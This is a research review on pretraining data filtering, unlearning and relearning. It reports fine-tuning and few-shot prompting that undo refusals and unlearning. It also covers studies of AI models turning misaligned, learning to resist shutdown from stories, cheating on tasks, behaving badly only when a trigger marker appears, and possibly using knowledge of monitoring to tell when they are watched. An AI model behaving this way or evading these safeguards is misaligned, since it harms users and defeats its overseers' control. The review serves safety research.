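A model could be bad at predicting medical papers and still answer medical questions, particularly after masking, which interferes directly with the predictions that loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models further to answer questions and tested them on medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two of these, one of Indian entrance-exam questions and the other based on the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

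The models also wrote free-form answers to commonly searched health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. According to the paper's main text, the token-filtered models' answers were a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's, and a quarter as likely to be relevant. A figure caption instead gives a reduction of up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance. Document filtering did less damage. All the models performed about equally well on general instructions.

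The sample answers are easier to judge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also described food as the source, but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, three of the four models discussed the temperature outside or something similar.

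None of these filtered models responded that it didn't know the answer. A confident wrong answer to a weapons question might be acceptable or even useful, but a member of the public asking about a symptom needs the model to decline to answer.

### Learning to refuse

A model that was never trained on text about a subject might have trouble recognising questions about it, and so be harder to train to refuse them. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer all others, then tried them on new questions of both kinds.

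The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. So only token removal showed an advantage, and a developer who filters documents might end up with a model that is harder to control.

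The researchers think this is because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Consistent with this explanation, a further test found that small token-filtered models separated medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse the whole forget domain, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and discuss another.

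### Labelling tokens cheaply

Nobody can pay experts to mark billions of individual words. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The procedure went as follows:

1. They took the features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and had one language model describe each feature and another decide whether the description was medical. About 600 well-described medical features remained.
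2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This is how the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets marked, and not just its last word.

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the full training set would have taken too much compute, so they ran it on a sample and used 8.2 million of the labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. A classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program, so they combined two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The resulting classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues had used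 to classify documents.

This recipe needs features that match the forget domain. A large subject like medicine has plenty, but a particular technique for altering a virus may have none. The researchers also tried a cruder method, in which a language model labelled whole sentences or documents and every token in them got the same label. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size.

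### Labelling errors and stricter cut-offs

Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random before filtering. Flipping one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first small increases in the error rate reduced the slowdown sharply, and further increases had less effect.

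Random errors are probably less harmful than a real classifier's errors in one respect. They leave scattered words from every part of the subject in the training data, while a real classifier might miss one technique completely and leave in every description of it.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off for removing text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 90% of the medical tokens and wrongly removes 5% of the others, while a stricter setting catches 99% and wrongly removes 30%. The stricter setting lets through a tenth as much medical text but still keeps 70% of the other text, compared with 95% before. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better trade-off as models grew, although they also made the models worse at everything.

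This argument relies on large models being able to learn harmless subjects from less text, but the same ability should also help them learn the dangerous subject from the fragments the filter missed.

### Evidence that filtering works better in larger models

Document filtering and token filtering both caused a greater slowdown in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Two later studies provide evidence about whether this trend is real.

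In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their dual-use data included papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the subjects that worry developers than general medicine is. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the retained ones. They removed whole collections of documents, so the result supports the trend for filtering in general, not for token filtering in particular. They speculate that small models improve mostly by learning the general structure of language, which they can learn just as well from filtered text, while larger models gain more from facts about the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*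 (2026) examines the effect of size in models trained on proteins.

The other study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is closer to a replication. It rebuilt the medical experiment at four model sizes and measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine, token filter | Medicine, document filter | Biology, token filter | Biology, document filter |
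| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 224 million | 2.47 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 521 million | 2.61 | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 1,030 million | 3.04 | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.44 |

As models got larger, the medical gap grew with token filtering and stayed flat with document filtering. Some of the last increase under token filtering may come from a change of settings, since the filter removed 20% of the text at the largest size and 15% at the others.

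The gap in loss can stay flat while the slowdown grows, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing. With the formula above and α at 0.05, a gap of 0.5 is a slowdown of 22 when the unfiltered model's loss is 3.0, and of 38 when it is 2.5. Whether filtering "gets more effective with scale" therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

At every model size and with both filters, the damage to medicine was roughly three to four times the damage to biology. Token filtering therefore looks stronger than document filtering in this experiment, but not more selective. The comparison isn't decisive, because a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine might have harmed biology more. In the original study, token filtering did better on that matched comparison.

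### Whether much larger models will fill the gaps

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, but the danger depends on what the filtered model can do. If a developer uses 100 times as much computing and the slowdown grows tenfold, the filtered model still improves at the removed subject as much as an unfiltered model would with ten times the computing. The filtered models' loss on medical text kept falling as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. Taken at face value, the trend means filtering delays a dangerous ability longer as models grow but does not rule it out.

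Larger models also train on more text, so a filter that misses a fixed share of the dangerous material lets more of it through. Suppose a dangerous subject accounts for one token in a million and the filter misses 5% of those tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the medical experiment would have trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, so about 1,800 dangerous tokens, or a few pages, would get through. In the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, about 295,000 would get through, enough to fill two or three books, though much of that text might be repetition. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering.

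Even a perfect filter might fail if a model can deduce the missing facts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances between known cities and places with made-up names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single statement revealed which place a made-up name stood for. The model could still often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four kinds of task the team tried with both, though the ability was unreliable in both models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar difference between model sizes. GPT-4o could use facts it had learned about fictional chatbots to work out which of them had produced some examples, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

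These experiments show that models can combine scattered hints, and that stronger models do it better. They are weaker evidence about filtering, because the models already knew a lot about Paris and only had to match a new name to it. A model trained on filtered data would have to work out the missing knowledge itself, which is much harder when that knowledge originally came from experiments.

Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend could reverse, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and less effective after that. They think filtering would still be useful, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length in writing before answering, which would give a monitoring system more chances to notice. This helps only a developer that can monitor the model, so it offers little for open-weight models. It also depends on the model writing out its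 deductions. The model that identified Paris did so without any written reasoning, apparently during fine-tuning.

A developer could test for a reversal by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, at several much larger sizes and checking whether the filtered models' scores on the removed subject start to catch up with the unfiltered models' scores. The tests would need separate scores for facts that a model could deduce and facts that someone had to discover in a laboratory, since an average over both could hide a reversal on the deducible facts.

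## Why harmful knowledge and harmful tendencies respond differently

Filtering dual-use biology and medicine out of training data has kept models from learning those subjects. But when researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on the unfiltered data. A developer that filters data to remove a tendency, such as abusiveness or a readiness to help with crimes, could therefore make the problem worse.

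### Models trained on toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that built WMDP) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

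Without further treatment, adding 4chan posts made the models more toxic. The order reversed once the team tried to reduce the toxicity, as the Toxigen scores show:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
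| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers find a direction in that activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then push the activity the other way. This works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something useful. The team measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

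E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with medicine. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the direction for medicine. With an entanglement of 0.2, it moves only 2.

Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that is entangled with other features. In a toy network, a rare pattern became much less entangled as they added more examples of it. In the larger models, training with 4chan posts made simple classifiers that read the internal activity only about one percentage point more accurate, on average, at recognising toxic text. But more of the model's components became very good at distinguishing toxic text, and steering acts on only the best 30.

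Strong steering also damaged the models' general ability, especially the 4chan model's. A fairer comparison uses settings that left both models with about the same loss on ordinary text. At those settings, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model on Toxigen (8 against 20) but not on Real Toxicity Prompts (14 against 13). The results for training on pairs of answers are more convincing, because the 4chan model was less toxic on both collections with almost no difference in loss. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan posts, so the experiment doesn't support adding as much toxic text as possible.

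### Models trained only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had the opposite aim of making pretraining data safer. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning of this kind often weakens refusals.

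After the mathematics training, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding moderately harmful text, rewritten to explain its risks, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

Filtering alone accounts for only the modest rise from 38.8% to 43.8%. The larger improvements came from adding text that showed the model how to respond to harm, so they don't show that raw harmful text is good for a model. In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, much of the same team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on safe text throughout were less safe, straight out of pretraining, than models that also received rewritten harmful text and refusals.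 With ordinary text generation, the best results came from introducing this material 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining. The comparison did not include a model trained on raw text, so it doesn't show that raw harmful text helps either.

### The retest and the hypothesis

O'Brien and colleagues had found that their biology filter worked well, so they tested two of the Maini team's models, one filtered and one unfiltered, to see why the results differed. They attacked both models in several ways and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to fine-tuning on examples of compliance. It was much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the attacker puts examples of compliance in the prompt before making the real request.

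They suggest that a filter can remove the source of harmful knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A harmful tendency doesn't require precise information, which implies that models learn it from so much ordinary text that a filter can't remove it all.

This fits both kinds of experiment well. A model can't explain how to grow a particular virus without details that few documents contain. Writing an abusive message on request takes ordinary vocabulary and the habit of doing what users ask, both of which a model can learn almost anywhere in its training data.

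The hypothesis explains why filtering might fail to remove a tendency, but not why it would make the model harder to control. To explain that, both earlier teams argue that a model has to recognise harmful behaviour before later training can teach it to avoid that behaviour. The 4chan experiment supports keeping the two explanations separate, because leaving out the toxic posts made the untreated model less toxic but made the remaining toxicity harder to reduce.

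A model can sometimes recognise a subject without knowing much about it. The models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* could still learn to refuse questions about medicine after token filtering. But a subject is probably easier to recognise than an intention, because a request for a threatening letter may use the same words as a request for a letter of complaint.

### What would refute the hypothesis

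The evidence comes from models of different sizes, with different filters and different attacks. Restoring a model's knowledge of virology also means teaching it thousands of facts, while undoing its refusals means teaching it one habit. Restoring the knowledge could therefore take longer even if both filters had worked equally well.

A better test would filter a narrow subject and a tendency out of the training data for the same kind of model, then use comparable attacks on both. The hypothesis would be in doubt if the tendency stayed absent after few-shot prompting and substantial fine-tuning, or if a model learned a rare fact even though the filter had removed nearly every document containing it. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should also work less well for facts that appear in many documents, which researchers could check by counting the documents that contain each fact.

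Two experiments on fine-tuning data give mixed evidence. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers used a prompt asking for harmful actions to generate examples of an AI agent at work, then removed those actions from the data. Models trained on the remaining data still became misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. The researchers think the tendency was spread through the whole dataset, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, but they did not establish how. This result supports the hypothesis, though data written by a model with a harmful prompt may carry more hidden traces of the tendency than ordinary web text.

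*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) had more success with a filter based on predictions of which examples would cause misalignment. On ordinary chat data, this filter led to the least misalignment in all four models tested, tying with a simpler classifier on one. Removing half the data at random usually did worse than removing nothing, so training on less data does not explain the benefit. But on a separate test with GPT-4.1, the margin of error overlapped with the result for no filtering. Filtering can apparently reduce a tendency when a small set of examples produces it, which is easier to arrange in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

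### Skills such as programming and persuasion

Programming is a skill rather than a fact or a tendency. Like knowledge, it requires precision, because a program with one wrong symbol may not run. But a model learns it from a huge number of examples, and it overlaps heavily with reasoning and mathematics, so removing every document that teaches programming would take away much more than programming. Removing only hacking, as Moonshot tried to do, is harder because the developer must separate it from the rest of programming.

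Some parts of a skill may still depend on particular data. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a programming language called Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on worked examples that used only half the rules. After fine-tuning, the models used those rules more often and the other half less. Reading about the rules was therefore a poor substitute for seeing them used, which gives some support to withholding worked examples of a harmful skill when a developer can't withhold knowledge of it. Attacking a computer system is much more complicated than following a punctuation rule, though, and a model might work out the missing steps.

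A skill can also depend on text that contains no example of it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that a tiny model lost a rare rule about pronouns when researchers changed how often different pronouns appeared elsewhere in its training text, even though they deleted no examples of the rule. The loss curve didn't show that the model had lost the rule. A developer that filters for one skill should test other skills too, because it can't tell from the removed documents alone what the model will lose.

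Persuasion is probably even harder to filter than programming. Models can learn it from advertisements, speeches, novels, reviews and ordinary arguments, so there is no separate subject to remove. A developer could filter out manuals on manipulation, but the model would still train on many examples of people changing one another's minds. None of these experiments tested persuasion, so this is a prediction from the hypothesis. The developer might have more success by not rewarding persuasion in post-training.

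### Text about misbehaving AI systems

Training data includes a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, raised the worry that such text could cause the behaviour it describes. For example, a model that has learned that AI systems resist being switched off might do the same when told it is an AI.

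Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, they used keywords to remove most text about AI, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept that text and added artificial documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, divided into two sets. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only one of the sets. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

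| Training text | Covered situations | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly changed a tendency here, so it doesn't work only on knowledge. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, not just the stories about misbehaviour, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. The unfiltered model and the one trained on extra bad examples both picked the bad action close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random. This suggests weak preferences more than a strong tendency to misbehave.

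Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and doing both worked no better than adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues note that many of the good examples describe an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about such situations.

After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaviour chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model, a reversal like the one in the 4chan experiment. In a forum post also called *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reports that further harmless fine-tuning moved the models back towards their earlier behaviour, so the effects of pretraining may return after a developer appears to have trained them away. In a comment on *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader suggests that filtering out discussion of AI could also indirectly make models less aligned.

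Later experiments mostly added text in midtraining, which is much less expensive than repeating pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The good and bad documents still had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved about equally well, and better than a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour, in either kind of document, may help a model learn good behaviour later, which fits the idea that recognition matters.

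The effects of added text can also be fragile. Baines and colleagues trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that assign ships by a fair set of rules instead of choosing the cheapest. After fine-tuning on examples where both approaches gave the same answer, the model followed the rules 90% of the time when they conflicted. That rate fell to 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the cheapest ship instead. The model endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

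Other results are more encouraging. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which documents about the company's principles improved behaviour on new agent tasks, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the Tice experiments, criticises Anthropic for giving too little detail for others to repeat this work. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which models that learned to cheat on tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad stopped this wider misbehaviour.

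In a related approach that Young summarises, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, which a new marker switches on. This training could confine some misbehaviour to that mode. Such methods keep the description of bad behaviour and change what the model associates it with.

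The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether added text has lasting effects in realistic use. The effect of removing text is less certain, because only Tice and colleagues filtered AI text out of pretraining, and they tested small models on multiple-choice questions. Their group now plans to move away from full pretraining runs, so better evidence on filtering may have to come from other researchers.

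### A criterion for developers

Filtering works best for narrow facts that appear in relatively few documents. For a tendency, the developer should ask whether the model needs to recognise the behaviour to avoid it. If it does, the developer should usually keep some examples, preferably with explanations of what is wrong with them, and test the model after post-training, because testing it before then can give the opposite result.

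A model doesn't need to know someone's home address to avoid revealing it, so filtering out addresses makes sense. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal details from all pretraining data, along with sexually explicit and similar material. The case for removing the explicit material is less clear, because the model may need to recognise it to refuse to produce it. A model that has never read about scams may also help write one without recognising it.

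Some facts also make a bad tendency more dangerous. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might filter out detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, because a misaligned model could use them to work out when someone was watching. A model doesn't need those details to behave well.

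## Unlearning compared with never learning

If a developer did not filter its training data, or the filter failed, its model already contains the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning takes far less computing than a new training run, but the knowledge often comes back after a small amount of additional training.

Researchers first developed unlearning to protect privacy. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015 and wanted a model to behave as if it had never trained on a particular person's records. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, still consider privacy its most viable use, because the developer knows exactly which records to remove. It is harder to specify what to remove for a dangerous capability, which can draw on many pieces of knowledge that are mostly harmless on their own.

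### How the main methods work

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's loss, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it on text from the forget domain. This tends to damage unrelated knowledge too, so developers usually add a second term that protects the retain domain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined objective, called gradient difference, as

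L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

Training minimizes L = αL_retain − L_forget, where L_forget is the model's loss on the forget text, L_retain is its loss on ordinary text, and α sets the weight on ordinary text. Because L_forget is subtracted, L falls as the model gets worse at the forget domain. If L_forget rises from 2 to 5, the model's typical probability for the correct token falls from about 14% to less than 1%.

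Gradient ascent trains a model to increase its loss on the text it should forget. Loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the model has become useless at the subject, and other abilities suffer. When Li and colleagues applied LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, to the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, its score on WMDP's biology questions fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its score on the general test MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2%. A variant called maximum entropy avoids loss that grows without limit by training the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads the text to be forgotten.

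The method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP in 2024 scrambles the model's internal representations instead of its outputs. Later papers call it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and describe an objective of this form:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

- x_f is a passage from the forget domain, and x_r is a passage of ordinary text.
- h(x) is the list of numbers that the model produces at one chosen layer when it reads x. h₀(x) is the list that the original model produced there.
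- u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push along it.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two such lists.
- α again sets the weight of the ordinary text.

The first term trains the model to respond to every dangerous passage with the same meaningless signal, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps its response to ordinary text the same. When Li and colleagues first described the method, they took the difference between the model's responses to "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", and pushed its responses to dangerous text toward the novice rather than in a random direction.

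This method worked much better than gradient ascent. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell only to 57.0%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The team had collected harmless biology text to protect such subjects but got better results with general encyclopedia articles, because text too similar to the material being unlearned taught the model what it was supposed to forget.

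Circuit breaking is similar, but its target depends on the model's original internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues describe training small add-on sets of weights at several layers so that the model's internal activity on a dangerous passage is at right angles to the original activity. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model not to show it.

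### Hidden knowledge

The first tests of RMU's predecessor were encouraging. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search found prompts that drew an answer from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues concluded that the method did more than mask the knowledge, but acknowledged that people could still retrain an open-weight model on the subject.

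Other studies in 2024 cast doubt on that conclusion. Deeb and Roger proposed a strict definition of removal, under which the model's weights and the removed fact must share zero mutual information. For example, if a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, unlearning has removed that fact only if the resulting weights give no clue to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

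Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so researchers devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Retraining could not teach the model the answers to those 157, so any it got right must have survived in the weights.

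For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. This was true of gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had not reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by more than 5%. The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on a four-choice test, an 88% recovery would be a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original advantage over guessing. Even with that adjustment, unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

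Further training may be able to reverse unlearning because the methods leave knowledge in the model. Li and colleagues changed only three neighbouring layers, so facts stored elsewhere in the model probably stayed there. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of RMU which found that much of its effect came from noise that the model adds to its own processing when it detects a dangerous subject. Further training can presumably switch off the noise without teaching the model anything about the subject.

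Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning appeared more robust for facts they had added in a separate round of fine-tuning. In many studies, researchers add made-up facts to a model this way and then try to remove them. The results may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge acquired in pretraining.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally persist after small amounts of fine-tuning and in unfamiliar situations, such as questions in another language, but methods often failed to achieve this and could damage knowledge the model should keep. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that many methods still suppress a model's outputs without fully removing the knowledge, and that fine-tuning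 on harmless, unrelated text can bring it back.

Barez and colleagues doubt that better algorithms would be enough. Some of their reasons apply to filtering too, such as the risk that a model rebuilds missing knowledge from what remains. But with unlearning, each round also starts from a model that the previous round damaged. A developer that keeps finding new things to remove would gradually lose the model's other capabilities.

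Several newer methods try to address relearning directly. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes relearning to "spurious suppressors", parts of the model that learn to block the knowledge while leaving it in place. Its method prevents training from activating neurons that would normally be inactive, which leaves fewer ways for these suppressors to form.

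In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a model can learn a subject after release. They took a 2-billion-parameter model that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors and applied four unlearning methods to it as a precaution. One of these methods, RMU, reduced the model's score for reproducing such facts to 0.032, but fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors raised it to 0.257.

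Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the score without changing how fast it can rise. For one small step of fine-tuning, they show that

gain in score ≤ η × K × G

approximately, where η is the size of the step, K is the most that the score can change for a given change in the weights, and G is the strength of the training signal that reaches the parts of the model relevant to the subject. Their method reduces G. It finds the units that change most when a copy of the model studies the subject, then pushes the inputs to those units so far below zero that their outputs barely respond. Almost no training signal gets through.

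The researchers report that their method resists relearning better than older methods, including on WMDP. But in a preliminary experiment, completely blocking the training signal to the most relevant 10% of units reduced what the model learned by only 24%, so most of the learning happened elsewhere in the model. The protection also holds only against the kinds of fine-tuning the developer anticipated, and anyone with the weights can try others.

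Teaching the model falsehoods has not worked either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with incorrect content, then added these versions to the midtraining data of models trained on filtered data. The resulting models were not convincingly more resistant to relearning than models trained with filtering alone, and their scores on the real questions often rose. The team suspects that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

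### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also keep unwanted knowledge from passing to the student.

The experiment used two small models of 100 million parameters, one trained on English and Korean and the other, called the oracle, trained only on English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had completely unlearned Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate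 the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The experiment explains a lot about why unlearning fails. Two models can give the same answers while one still has most of what it needs to give different ones, and a training objective based only on the answers scores both the same. A fresh student is different because it never had the knowledge and the teacher's outputs no longer convey it.

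A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students again resisted relearning much better than the teachers did, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher. In an arithmetic experiment meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a teacher that was poor at both, and its student did less well.

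Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing. To reduce this, the team damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repaired it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − m) × θ_unlearned + m × s × N

θ_unlearned stands for the weights of the unlearned model, N for random numbers and s for their scale. The fraction m sets how much of the old model to destroy. At 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and at 1 nothing of the teacher's weights is left. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but also meant more computing to repair it. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

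A developer that has already trained its model and regrets what the model learned can save money by unlearning rather than retraining. A developer that hasn't started training would do better to filter the training data, which costs far less.

The method is also less proven on realistic knowledge. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power might do better, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

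### Filtering and unlearning under the same attacks

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking. Before any further changes to the weights, the two defences worked about equally well. Circuit breaking led to slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering led to slightly lower scores when the models could not see the answer choices.

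The difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on the papers from WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times longer than the post-training defences. The exact multiple is uncertain, partly because earlier studies tested their defences under different conditions, but those studies generally found that a few hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo them.

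The difference was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subject. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU in their medical experiment. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as models treated with RMU. The ratio was 3 when the tokens were masked and 1.5 when whole documents were removed. Their summary that filtering is ten times more robust therefore applies only to their strongest filter. RMU also weakened faster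 than filtering as the models grew.

Both studies tested document filtering, but one found a factor of 1.5 and the other a factor of more than ten. The subjects and unlearning methods differed, but the gap probably has more to do with how each study decided that a model had caught up. Rathi and Radford's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, not research papers, so a filtered model that trains on papers can match its loss partly by picking up how papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts, which take longer to learn than a writing style.

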